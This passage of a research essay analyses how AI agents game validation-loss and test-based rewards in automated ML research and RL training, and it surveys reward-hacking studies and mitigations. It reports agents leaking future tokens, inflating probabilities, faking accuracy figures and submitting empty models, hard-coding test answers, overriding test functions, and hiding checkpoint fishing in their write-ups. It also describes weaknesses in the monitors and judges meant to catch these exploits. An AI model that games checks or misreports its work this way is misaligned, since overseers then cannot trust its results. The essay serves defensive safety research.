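Oak blames the scoring function's location in a file that the agents could edit, and moved it to a protected file. The loop now also rejects a run if any probability is above 0.99 or below 0.01, or if the probabilities' average or spread looks odd. Oak writes that the check for edits to the protected file "solved the whole class of problem". That seems too optimistic, because the shifts were in the model's prediction function, and a protected evaluator would have called that function and scored its output in the same way. The largest shift that Oak quotes, 3.75, turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.977, which is within the new limits.

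A holdout, which Oak also recommends, would have exposed the problem, because shifts fitted to one set of matches are useless on others. After the fixes the score was 0.7449, and about 200 further iterations brought it to 0.7611, almost exactly the score that the sensible changes had produced.

### Seeing the next token

During training and ordinary evaluation, a Transformer processes a whole sequence at once and makes a prediction at every position. A mask keeps each position from using later tokens. If an edit removes the mask, or averages values over the whole sequence, information about the next token can reach the position that should predict it. Ordinary training then teaches the model to copy that token, since copying is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

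While Si and colleagues were developing their GPT-2 task, models several times lowered the loss by changing the attention mechanism in ways that leaked future tokens. Leaking just 3.5 percent of the tokens, if they were of average difficulty, would cut the baseline loss from 3.255 to 3.141, as much as the best recipe from the search did.

Si and colleagues fixed the evaluation settings and wrote a separate function that predicts one token at a time. It gives the model only the text so far, so the model can't read future tokens. They used the same evaluator for both their search loop and their policy training. For their maths task, they put all the validation code in a separate file that the system writing the code could not read or change.

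Predicting one token at a time is slow because, without reusing earlier calculations, a sequence of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 passes through the model instead of one. A faster test is to replace everything after some position with random tokens and check that the predictions up to that position stay the same. This test can miss a leak that occurs only on certain inputs, so it works better as a first filter than as a replacement for token-by-token prediction.

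Even when the model is sound, the code around it can leak information about the tokens it is meant to predict. Several Parameter Golf entries kept running counts of which tokens followed each short sequence (*n-gram* counts) and used them to raise the probability of likely tokens. In one version, some of these boosts were meant for tokens that continue a word. The code checked the token it was about to score and applied the boost only if that token did continue a word, so the boost never worsened the score by being applied at the wrong moment. A later entry removed the faulty parts and kept the one that used only past text, and that part remained in the winning model.

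### Probabilities that sum to more than one

Cross-entropy is a fair score because the probabilities assigned to all possible tokens must sum to one. Giving more probability to one token leaves less for the others, so a confident mistake raises the score sharply. Code that breaks this constraint can assign high probability to every token, which lowers the score without improving the model's predictions.

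Suppose only two words can come next, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The score is 1 bit whichever word comes. Now suppose the code reads the next word first, finds it in a cache of earlier phrases and raises its probability to 0.8. The score falls to 0.32 bits. But the other word would also have got 0.8 if it had come, so the probabilities sum to 1.6. A valid cache would have to set both probabilities before reading the next word. If it gave one word 0.8, it would have to give the other 0.2, and the score would be 2.32 bits when that other word came.

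In *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes how the organisers retroactively banned n-gram caching on 27 March. Maio's own entry, which relied on such a cache, had reached 0.9642 and lost its standing on the day Maio published an article about it. The organisers objected that the caches did not rescale the other probabilities and looked ahead at the token being scored. The titles of the entries with claimed scores of 0.0881 and 0.00000035 both mention n-grams.

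A second group of entries, with claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0, made a less obvious mistake. They combined the language model with PPM-D, an older compression method that predicts one byte at a time, so they had to convert each token's probability into probabilities for its bytes. For a token of $n$ bytes with probability $p$, they gave each byte a probability of $p^{1/n}$, which looks harmless because the byte probabilities multiply back to $p$.

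An example shows the problem. Suppose there are 100 equally likely next tokens, each made of a space and one other character. A correct byte-level prediction gives the space a probability of 1 and each character 0.01. PPM-D happens to predict exactly that. The entries' rule instead gives 0.1 to the space and 0.1 to the character. Averaging the two predictions gives:

$$\frac{1 + 0.1}{2} \times \frac{0.01 + 0.1}{2} = 0.55 \times 0.055 \approx 0.03$$

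Both methods assign each of the 100 tokens a probability of 1 percent. The mixture assigns each one 3 percent, so the probabilities sum to about 3 instead of 1. This lowers the score from 6.6 bits per token to about 5, although neither method has information that the other lacks.

The correct conversion adds up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with the same bytes. In the example, the result is still 6.6 bits. *Parameter Golf* reports that PPM-D gave no improvement in the contest with this conversion.

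An evaluator can prevent both errors by asking for the full set of probabilities, checking that they sum to one, and only then revealing the next token.

### Counting the bytes

Bits per byte divides the model's total loss in bits by the number of bytes in the text, so code that overcounts the bytes lowers the score without improving the model. Suppose tokens average 4.5 bytes, but the code counts one extra byte for every tenth token. The average becomes 4.6, and a score of 1.050 falls to 1.027. That drop is as large as most of the improvement from Karpathy's longer overnight session. Autoresearch avoids this risk by keeping the tokeniser and the evaluation function in the frozen file, but a contest that allows new tokenisers can't do this.

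An agent can also lower the score by changing the text. One Parameter Golf entry converted the text to lower case before splitting it into tokens. This lowered the score because the model no longer had to predict capital letters, while the text's length in bytes stayed about the same. The organisers ruled this out because the original text could not be recovered.

A later entry got much of the benefit legitimately. It lowercased the text and added markers to record the capitals, so "NASA" became an all-capitals marker followed by "nasa". The model still had to predict the markers, and the evaluator divided the loss by the number of bytes in the original text. Most leading entries then adopted this tokeniser along with its data-preparation script, which spread the overlap between training and validation documents.

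### The log and the clock

Even when the evaluation is correct, the reward can be wrong if it comes from a different number. A made-up score printed by a script is easy to spot, but errors in the arithmetic are harder to see. In the GPT-2 speed contest, a script that skipped 1 percent of the validation batches but still divided by the full number would turn a loss of 3.28 into 3.247. Under Tian and Yang's reward, that would earn the full bonus for beating the target.

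Tian and Yang trained a policy on this contest, so they needed safeguards that didn't require a person to read each script. Every script had to validate on exactly 10,485,760 tokens, once every 125 steps and again at the end. The system rejected any edit to the lines that log the validation loss.

Protecting those lines doesn't protect the numbers that reach them, so GPT 5.6 Terra, which turned the policy's proposals into code, also acted as a judge. It read each finished script three times and voted on whether to fail it for breaking the rules. Its instructions list the likely violations:

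- scoring fewer tokens while dividing by the full count;
- failing to average the loss over all eight GPUs, or dividing it by an extra factor;
- validating on training data, invented text or a chosen subset;
- filtering or reordering the data;
- printing a number other than the computed loss;
- changing when validation runs.

The judge's three votes come from one model with its randomness set to zero, so they will nearly always agree, and that model also wrote the code. A more serious weakness is that the list doesn't mention future tokens, and the judge is instructed not to flag changes to attention. The leak that Si and colleagues ran into several times was a change to attention. The judge might still catch it by reasoning carefully about what next-token prediction means, but Tian and Yang describe no separate test for it.

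Parameter Golf had a simpler problem with the log, because each model had one score before compression and another after. According to a contest guide hosted by Mintlify, only the second counts. The evaluator compresses the model, unpacks it and scores the result.

Timing can fail in the same way as the log. If a script times itself, an agent can start the timer later or do useful work before it starts. Tian and Yang ignored the printed time and measured the whole process from launch to exit. Scripts that crash early to save time are a different problem, because the fault there is in the penalty for failure. Autoresearch is more exposed to timer manipulation because its five-minute limit excludes start-up and compilation, and the training loop is in the editable file. An edit could in principle start training before the timer.

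### How invalid ideas spread

OpenAI reports that when an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and "continued down the same invalid path". An agent that reads the leaderboard for ideas will naturally start with the lowest scores, and some of those came from invalid entries. A single loop has the same weakness because every later edit builds on the script with the best score.

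At times the contest received hundreds of entries a day, too many for the organisers to inspect by hand. They built a bot on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag suspicious entries for human review. OpenAI also reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. Rerunning an entry catches invented numbers and lucky runs, but it doesn't catch a score that comes from invalid probabilities, because the rerun will score just as well.

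### How often do agents game a score?

Contests can't show how often the score is gamed, because nobody knows how many bad entries went unnoticed. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tried to measure this. It ran search loops with three fixed models and gave each loop 100 steps to improve a public score. It used a private score that the agents never saw to check whether the improvement was real.

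In 43 of the tasks, agents had to speed up a GPU kernel. The public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the training speed of a full model that used it. Another ten tasks involved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing, with a few public test cases and a larger private set. The study counted a run as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not. By this measure, 73.8 percent of the kernel runs and 46.8 percent of the algorithm runs were reward hacking.

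Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, reprint the study in full, with rates for each model when the loop had no countermeasures:

| Model | Kernel tasks | Algorithm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

These figures are much too high to read as rates of cheating. If a kernel takes up 2 percent of training time, doubling its speed cuts training time by only 1 percent, which could easily be lost in timing noise. The study would then count honest, successful work as reward hacking. According to the study, a single edit can introduce a real exploit, for example by turning off gradients or writing a kernel that works only for certain input sizes. But its definition can't distinguish exploits from improvements too small to matter, so the rates are better read as how often a public gain failed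 to carry over.

With more searching, the gap between the share of kernel tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. This is consistent with the early steps finding most of the real improvements.

The study also asked the model to review its own history for signs of reward hacking. On the kernel tasks, a review after each step with probability 0.15 cut the rate from 78.5 to 61.5 percent, but probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20 didn't help. There is no obvious reason why only the middle value would work, so part of the benefit may be chance. Reviewing after every new best score cut the kernel rate to 59.1 percent, but raised the rate on the algorithm tasks from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

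*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote the program around a language model and kept the versions with the best grades. On kernel tasks built to the same design, later versions gamed the score less than earlier ones, although the grade didn't measure gaming. The paper doesn't identify which rewrites were responsible, but the result is evidence that selecting on a score doesn't always produce agents that exploit it more.

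### Exploits, accidents and permitted tricks

The cases above differ widely in how much anyone meant to cheat. At one extreme, an agent in *SpecBench* was told to write a compiler but produced 2,900 lines of code that recognised the test programs and looked up the answers. At the other, the contestants with overlapping data had only copied a script.

The rules also allow some methods that don't improve the model itself. *Evaluation Strategies*, a guide to Parameter Golf, describes a common one. The simplest evaluation cuts a document into separate chunks, so the model has almost no context for the first words of each chunk. Overlapping the chunks and scoring only the later words of each gives the model more context for every prediction. This can lower the score by hundredths of a bit per byte without changing the model's weights. It is a sensible way to use a language model, but a researcher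 looking for better training methods would learn nothing from the gain.

The score can't separate these cases because it only averages how much probability the correct tokens received, regardless of where that probability came from. The size of a gain doesn't reliably separate them either. A score of 0.0881 is plainly suspicious, but the accidental leak scored 1.043 and the disputed entry 1.0600, one below and one above the winner's 1.0565. Telling them apart required examining the code and the origin of the data, and applying a written rule.

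A holdout catches only some of these exploits. It exposes a model trained on the validation text, or a list of shifts fitted to particular tennis matches, because neither works on new data. But a model that can see the next token has the same advantage on any text, and so does code whose probabilities sum to three, so running the same faulty evaluator on a holdout would reproduce the false gain. Having the model write text is a better test for a future-token leak, because there is no next token to copy until the model has generated one.

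## What changes when the reward trains the agent instead of only selecting its edits?

When the reward trains the agent, a flaw in the evaluator can change how the agent behaves later, on the same script and perhaps on others. If a search loop keeps an edit that leaks future tokens, the researcher can delete the script and its log, and the next session starts with the same language model as before. With policy training, each time the policy samples the leaking edit and is rewarded for it, it becomes more likely to make that edit again. Studies have found this effect in coding agents whose reward comes from software tests, but nobody seems to have measured it for a policy trained on validation loss.

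The damage is also harder to undo. Suppose the policy learned an exploit at epoch 20 of a run as long as Si and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, and the researchers noticed at epoch 68. Returning to the epoch-20 weights would discard about 20,000 GPU-hours of training, along with anything useful the policy had learned since. They could instead repair the evaluator and continue, hoping the exploit fades once it stops earning reward. In one run described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of agents, the developers merged 305 such fixes across 114 repositories of training tasks.

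Policy training also gives rare exploits more chances to appear. If one edit in a thousand hits a flaw, there is a 12 percent chance that a session of 126 experiments will include such an edit. Over the 8,700 ideas in the GPT-2 experiment, the chance is above 99.9 percent.

### One exploit in a group of 16

Suppose a policy proposes 16 edits to the autoresearch script, and the reward is the drop in bits per byte below the current best. Five edits help slightly, five do nothing and five hurt slightly. The sixteenth leaks future tokens and lowers bits per byte by 0.080. The last column shows the advantages GRPO would give if the sixteenth edit had done nothing instead.

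| Kind of edit | Number | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | +0.080 | +3.84 | – |
| Real improvement | 5 | +0.002 | −0.12 | +1.08 |
| No effect | 5 | 0 | −0.22 | +0.26 |
| Harmful | 5 | −0.004 | −0.43 | −1.39 |

The exploit takes all the positive advantage. The real improvements now fall below the group's mean, so the update makes them slightly less likely.

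A more extreme exploit would change little. If a share $f$ of the group uses the exploit and the other edits all score about the same, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{exploit}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}, \qquad A_{\text{honest}} = -\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

One exploit in a group of 16 therefore gets an advantage of at most 3.87, however low its score. As the exploit spreads, its advantage shrinks and the push against honest edits grows. Both have size 1 when half the group uses the exploit. Once every edit uses it, the group has no honest edit for comparison, and training can't easily recover without outside help.

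An exploit does less harm when tests only pass or fail, because it earns no more than a legitimate pass, whereas a broken validation score can exceed every legitimate one. But exploits can still account for a large share of the reward with tests. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which agents recovered answers left behind in the environment in 12.33 percent of their attempts at one set of coding tasks. Those attempts made up 42.84 percent of all attempts that earned a positive reward.

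### What happened when tests supplied the reward

The closest parallel to a flawed training script is in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, in groups of 16 answers. The prompt mentioned that `run_tests()` would check the solution. If an answer defined its own `run_tests()`, that version replaced the real one, so the model could pass without solving the problem. The prompt did not suggest doing this. In all ten runs on the standard problems, the model came to exploit the loophole more often than it solved problems correctly.

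Autoresearch has a similar weakness, because the script the agent edits also calls the evaluator and prints the score. Still, this and the other coding results are evidence by analogy, because a test suite differs from a validation loss.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied how a policy learns to cheat. Their models solved arithmetic puzzles by editing one file, but could also edit the file that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not learned to cheat and, before repeating reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions by a stronger model. About 1.2 percent of those solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats that remained in the data because the filter kept anything that passed the check. After reinforcement learning, one of the fine-tuned models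 cheated on 96 percent of puzzles, and the cheating carried over to ordinary coding problems.

This suggests how exploits could carry over from search into training. A developer might first train a policy to imitate the best-scoring edits from earlier search loops. If some of those edits scored well by breaking the evaluator, the policy would already have learned the exploit when reinforcement learning began.

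The Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained a larger model to fix bugs in real software projects. In the first run, which had no monitor, the share of fixes that passed the tests stayed high, but the share that passed without a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix, fell late in training. By the end, 68.8 percent of attempts passed, but only 40.2 percent passed without a shortcut. In a second run, a monitor penalised shortcuts. The overall pass rate was lower, at 61.1 percent, but 60.5 percent of attempts passed without a shortcut, so a developer who compared only test results would have chosen the worse model.

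However, the same monitor supplied the penalty and decided which attempts counted as clean, so any shortcut it missed would have inflated the monitored policy's clean rate. An independent check would give stronger evidence.

The Qwen team's data also suggest that a policy is more likely to learn a shortcut if it works. After the team had removed several known leaks from the tasks, but before it added the monitor, attempts that tampered with the test machinery passed only 41 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all attempts. Attempts that retrieved the finished solution passed 72 percent of the time. These are correlations, and agents may tamper more on tasks they find hard. But the pass rates fit the advantage calculation, in which training reinforces an exploit only if it earns more reward than the alternatives.

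#### Comparing models after training

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that allowed shortcuts, without training them on those tasks. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. The two share an architecture and pretraining data, but after pretraining, V3 learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

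In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the program that checked submissions and found that the program never loaded the model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining. The exact rates also look doubtful. By the stated sample sizes, each model had at most 275 scored attempts, so 0.6 percent would be fewer than two shortcuts, yet V3 has a nonzero rate in all four task families. The gap between the models is probably real, since 13.9 percent of 275 is about 38 shortcuts. But reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were trained partly with reinforcement learning, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks and had rates of 1.8 and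 1.2 percent on harder versions.

#### Effects beyond coding

The worry that a learned exploit could affect other behaviour comes mainly from a November 2025 study by Anthropic. According to Thaman's summary, a model that learned to hack its reward in coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated ways in some evaluations. For example, it pretended to share its developers' aims and acted in ways that resembled sabotage. Some countermeasures reduced these effects.

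Bypassing a test is an obvious form of cheating, and a model that learns to do it may also learn more generally to ignore what people want. It is unclear whether training on validation loss would have the same effect. An edit that averages values across a sequence can leak future tokens by accident, and a policy could learn to repeat that edit because it scores well, with nothing in its reasoning that resembles cheating.

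### Models that did not learn the exploit

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many versions of reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI then fine-tuned other models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Without a prompt to hack, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, used the new exploits in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5 percent.

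Wong and colleagues used a smaller model from the same Qwen 3 family, and it learned to hack in all their standard runs. One likely reason is that they left the same loophole open on every problem. A trick that works on one problem then works on all of them, so training has thousands of chances to reinforce it. When there are 26 kinds of exploit, a trick that works on one problem usually fails on the next. A policy trained to improve one script faces the same evaluator every time, so in this respect it is closer to Wong and colleagues' setup.

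Agents can also game a score they weren't trained on. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks on which one family of agent configurations gamed the specification in up to 47.9 percent of cases. So if a trained policy games its reward, that doesn't prove the training caused it. To tell, one also needs to know how often the agent gamed the reward before training.

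The two GPT-2 experiments are partly protected against reward gaming because another model writes the code. The policy can't learn to print a false score unless it can get that model to write code that does so. It can still learn to favour ideas that the other model tends to implement with a score-raising bug, even without either model searching for one.

### What the interventions reduced, and what they cost

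The simplest intervention during training is to subtract reward when a monitor flags an answer. Wong and colleagues tried this using two kinds of monitor, a language model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used a probe, but trained it on a large set of labelled shortcuts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of large language models, describes giving zero reward to every attempt that a grader confirms as a hack.

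| Intervention | Effect on hacking | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty from a general monitor (Wong and colleagues) | most runs still hacked | worse coding than training without the loophole |
| Easier training problems (Wong and colleagues) | 60% of runs hacked, down from 100% | needs problems the policy can often solve |
| Penalty from a specialised probe (Jiang and colleagues) | share of passing solutions that cheat fell from 82–91% to 1–5% | needs labelled examples of the shortcuts |
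| Monitor of the agent's actions, updated during training (Qwen team) | hacked passes fell from 28.6% to 0.6% of attempts | needs repeated reviews to find new shortcuts |
| Zero reward for confirmed hacks (*MiMo-V2.6*) | confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts | a grader must examine the attempts |
| Hardened tasks, no training (Thaman) | shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% | no clear loss of task success |

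The rows measure different things, so readers can't use them to rank the methods. Jiang and colleagues' starting rates are high because their prompts told the model to pass by any means. With a neutral prompt, the same model took shortcuts in only 0.9 percent of attempts.

The general monitors failed partly because policies learned exploits that the monitors missed, and partly because of how the rewards were set. A correct answer earned 3.0 and code that compiled earned 0.5. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of exploits, wrongly flags 10 percent of honest answers, and subtracts 3.0 for each flag. An exploit then earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ earns $0.5 + 3s - 0.3$. The two are equal at $s = 0.2$, so the exploit still earns more on average on any problem that the policy solves less than a fifth of the time. This helps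 explain why easier problems reduced hacking.

Raising the penalty fixes this sum but can cause other problems. Under the strongest penalty that Wong and colleagues tried, 40 percent of runs ended up giving almost no correct answers. A competing penalty in Jiang and colleagues' study made the policy stop writing solutions. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully removed hacking without reducing performance.

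When the reward is based on validation loss, the break-even formula for crash risk gives the chance of being caught at which an exploit no longer has a higher expected reward than honest work. Under the reciprocal reward of Si and colleagues, an exploit that lowers the reported GPT-2 loss to 0.1 would receive 10, compared with 0.307 for the baseline. A monitor that reset caught exploits to 0 would have to catch 97 percent of them to remove that advantage. Tian and Yang cap the bonus for beating the target and give invalid scripts −10. Leaving out the time penalty, the same exploit would receive 17.9 under their reward, against 12.73 for an honest script with a loss of 3.27, so a 19 percent chance of being caught would be enough to remove its advantage. Limiting the reward for very low losses is therefore an easy precaution, though it does nothing about exploits that are never caught.

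The timing of a correction also matters. The training system behind *MiMo-V2.6* sets a confirmed hack's reward to zero before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. In the example with 16 edits, this would restore the advantages in the last column. If the system discarded the exploit only after computing the advantages, the five real improvements would still each have an advantage of −0.12.

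#### Changing the prompt or the model's values

*Inoculation prompting* openly asks for the bad behaviour during training, so that the model learns to link it to the request. Developers then leave the request out when they use the model. Anthropic notes that this can reduce hacking when used during reinforcement learning, but that longer training weakened the effect in some cases. In an early version of the Qwen3-4B experiment, the model hacked little in some runs once the request was gone, but in others it had learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that protected best against hacking also hurt coding performance the most.

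Teaching the model good values beforehand didn't help much either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that GPT-OSS 20B still learned to hack its reward after such training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The fine-tuning did not prevent the wider misalignment that can follow from hacking.

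When the reward is based on validation loss, hardening the evaluator looks like the best first step, because it removes the reward for an exploit without relying on a monitor's judgement. Thaman's results support this, but the agents tested were not being trained on the hardened tasks, so they had less opportunity to find new weaknesses.

### Measuring it for validation loss

No published run seems to have trained a policy on validation loss and measured gaming before and after. Si and colleagues trained with an evaluator they had already repaired, and their main results don't include a gaming rate. The rejection rate of Tian and Yang's judge at each training step would be a useful first measure, although the judge could miss leaks through attention.

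A proper experiment needs two evaluators. The first would supply the reward and have a known flaw, such as scoring the whole sequence at once without checking for leaks. The second would have the model predict one token at a time and record the score where the policy can't see it. Both would score the same trained model, so the second evaluator adds no training runs. An edit would count as gaming if it improved the first evaluator's score by more than run-to-run noise but didn't improve the second's. This follows the design of *Countdown-Code*, where the true answer was always available but never part of the reward.

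The experiment would compare three groups that start from the same language model:

- a policy trained on the flawed score;
- a policy trained on the sound score;
- a search loop with fixed weights, selecting on the flawed score.

The researchers would sample edits from each policy before and after training, with an empty log so that the model can't copy earlier exploits from its prompt. They would do the same with the search loop's model, whose exploit rate should not change because its weights stay fixed.

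Researchers would repeat the test on a different training script with the same flaw, and on one with a different flaw. If gaming rose only on the original script, the policy would have learned a trick specific to that script. A rise on the script with a different flaw would be evidence of a more general tendency to game the reward. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark in which agents edit machine-learning code that contains planted shortcuts, offers another useful comparison by running each task with and without a prompt rule that warns against invalid methods.

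With five-minute runs, 500 edits take about 42 GPU-hours, and that many edits is enough to tell a gaming rate of 1 percent from one of 5 percent. Training on 100 batches of 64 edits would take about 530 GPU-hours. The training would need to be repeated several times, because on Wong and colleagues' easier problems the model learned the exploit in some runs and never did in others. Five repeats of both trained groups would take about 5,300 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the upper estimate for the original GPT-2 experiment.

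A smaller experiment could reuse old results. *Scientist World* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 1,500 research ideas that already had measured scores, which raised the median score of the model's ideas on new tasks. Researchers could train one policy on a stored set of edits that includes known exploits, and another on the same set without them. That would test whether learning from the exploits makes a policy propose more of them, but it would miss new exploits that a policy finds by running its own experiments.

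## Is a lower validation loss research progress?

A lower validation loss is research progress when the question is how to train a model more efficiently, but it is a poor measure for most other research questions. Research progress here means a result that helps with work beyond the script that produced it, such as a method others can extend, an explanation of when a change helps, or good evidence that an approach fails. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the research workflow of a frontier AI company into six categories and over sixty tasks, only some of which involve lowering a fixed score.

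### The case for the loss

Most new optimisers, learning-rate schedules and architectures for pretraining are meant to lower the loss for the same compute. Holding compute fixed rules out the easiest way to lower the loss, which is to use more compute. Runs can be short and need little compute, and researchers who disagree about whether an edit is interesting can still agree on its score, apart from the noise between runs.

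A loss target can also lead to real discoveries. The Muon optimiser came out of the GPT-2 speed contest, where it cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. Researchers have since studied and extended it on much larger models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers algorithmic progress the main source of recent growth in what models can do (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). If he is right, ways of getting more from the same compute are among the field's most valuable results.

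Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, so the loss is the key measure of AI progress. According to OpenAI's figures, as summarized by overfeed.news (2026) in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But these models had different compute budgets, so the trend reflects both better methods and more spending.

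Pretraining loss also misses what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls the loss "an excellent research tool" but gives examples where it ranks models wrongly. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists these OpenAI models with their scores on an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
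| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. So even if algorithms drove most of the recent growth in capability, some of them did not change the pretraining loss, and an agent that searched only for a lower loss would have had no reason to keep those.

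### Two edits with equal rewards

Suppose an agent tries two edits to the autoresearch script. One raises a learning rate, and the other adds a new mechanism for passing information between layers. If each lowers the score by 0.0012 bits per byte, the average for an accepted edit in Karpathy's longer H100 session, any reward based only on the score will be the same for both.

They can differ greatly in what they make possible later. Near its best value, a setting usually affects the loss quadratically, so a setting at distance $d$ from the optimum raises the loss by $kd^2$ for some constant $k$. If the edit moved the learning rate halfway to the optimum, then

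$$kd^2 - k\left(\tfrac{d}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{3}{4}kd^2 = 0.0012$$

This makes $kd^2$ equal to 0.0016, so further tuning of that learning rate can gain at most 0.0004. The new mechanism still runs on settings that suited the old design, and it may have useful variants. If five later edits build on it and gain 0.0010 each, it has made a further gain of 0.0050 possible.

Reinforcement learning can account for some of this difference, because it can credit an action with rewards that arrive later. A common method multiplies each later reward by a discount for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.9, and with the follow-up edits coming immediately afterwards, the mechanism's credit is

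$$0.0012 + 0.0010\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + 0.9^5) \approx 0.0049$$

The learning rate's credit is at most 0.0016. However, this method also credits the mechanism with any unrelated gains that follow it, and leaves out whatever other people do with it after the session. It wouldn't have helped the policy that Si and colleagues trained, which proposed one idea at a time for an unmodified script, so there were no later rewards to count.

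A new mechanism may also score worse at first. If this one had scored 0.0010 worse than the original design under the old settings, the autoresearch loop would have dropped it before anyone tuned it. A failed edit that rules out a whole family of changes could save days of compute, but it gets no more reward than a random change with an equally bad score. The agent also gets no reward for choosing a good question, since the researcher settled the question when choosing the score.

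### Tuning, new algorithms and explanations

In the search loops that Si and colleagues ran with fixed models, most ideas introduced something new instead of changing existing settings. These algorithmic ideas made up 69 to 91 percent of proposals on the GPT-2 task, depending on the model. He and colleagues found that tuning dominated the later part of a search, but the two findings are compatible because He and colleagues counted accepted edits, while Si and colleagues counted all proposals.

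On the maths task, algorithmic ideas gave the best result for two of the three models:

| Model (fixed weights) | Share of ideas that change settings | Best accuracy from settings | Best accuracy from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7% | 50.4% | 61.6% |

The boundary between the two categories depends on the starting code. Si and colleagues counted as "settings" anything that the existing configuration options allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's winning recipe replaced GRPO's objective with a plain policy gradient. This change is listed under settings, presumably because the script already offered that objective, although it sounds like a new algorithm.

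The winning accuracy of 69.4 percent also doesn't show why the recipe worked. GRPO, like PPO, limits how far each probability can usefully move while it takes several steps on one batch. If the script took only one step per batch, the limit would never apply, and the two objectives would give the same update apart from how they scale the advantages. Most of the gain would then have to come from tuning. If the script took several steps, the limit may have been slowing learning. These explanations lead to different advice for other scripts.

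Another of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas, adjusting the difficulty of the training questions as the model improved, scored 64.0 percent against a baseline of 48.0 percent. But the idea also included "the proven hyper-parameters" from earlier attempts, which may have produced the whole gain. A run with the same settings and no difficulty adjustment would help separate the two effects. An agent rewarded only for better scores has little incentive to propose that run.

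Several ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had no search tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested rewarding answers for differing from others in their group. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested mixing each token's representation with those of the two or three tokens before it, much like a recently published design called the canon layer. This is good evidence that models can propose ideas researchers consider worth publishing. Still, Si and colleagues didn't assess or reward novelty, so an already published idea received the same reward as a new one with the same score.

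### Tests of whole research projects

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether agents with fixed weights could invent a method as good as a recent human one. The task was to find a better way to train a language model after pretraining, and each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither of the first two models had seen SDPO.

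GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous interpretation, and 15 percent after Epoch adjusted for the method's slower training. Even that improvement seems to have come from existing methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted them. A search loop that kept the best score would have counted these gains as real.

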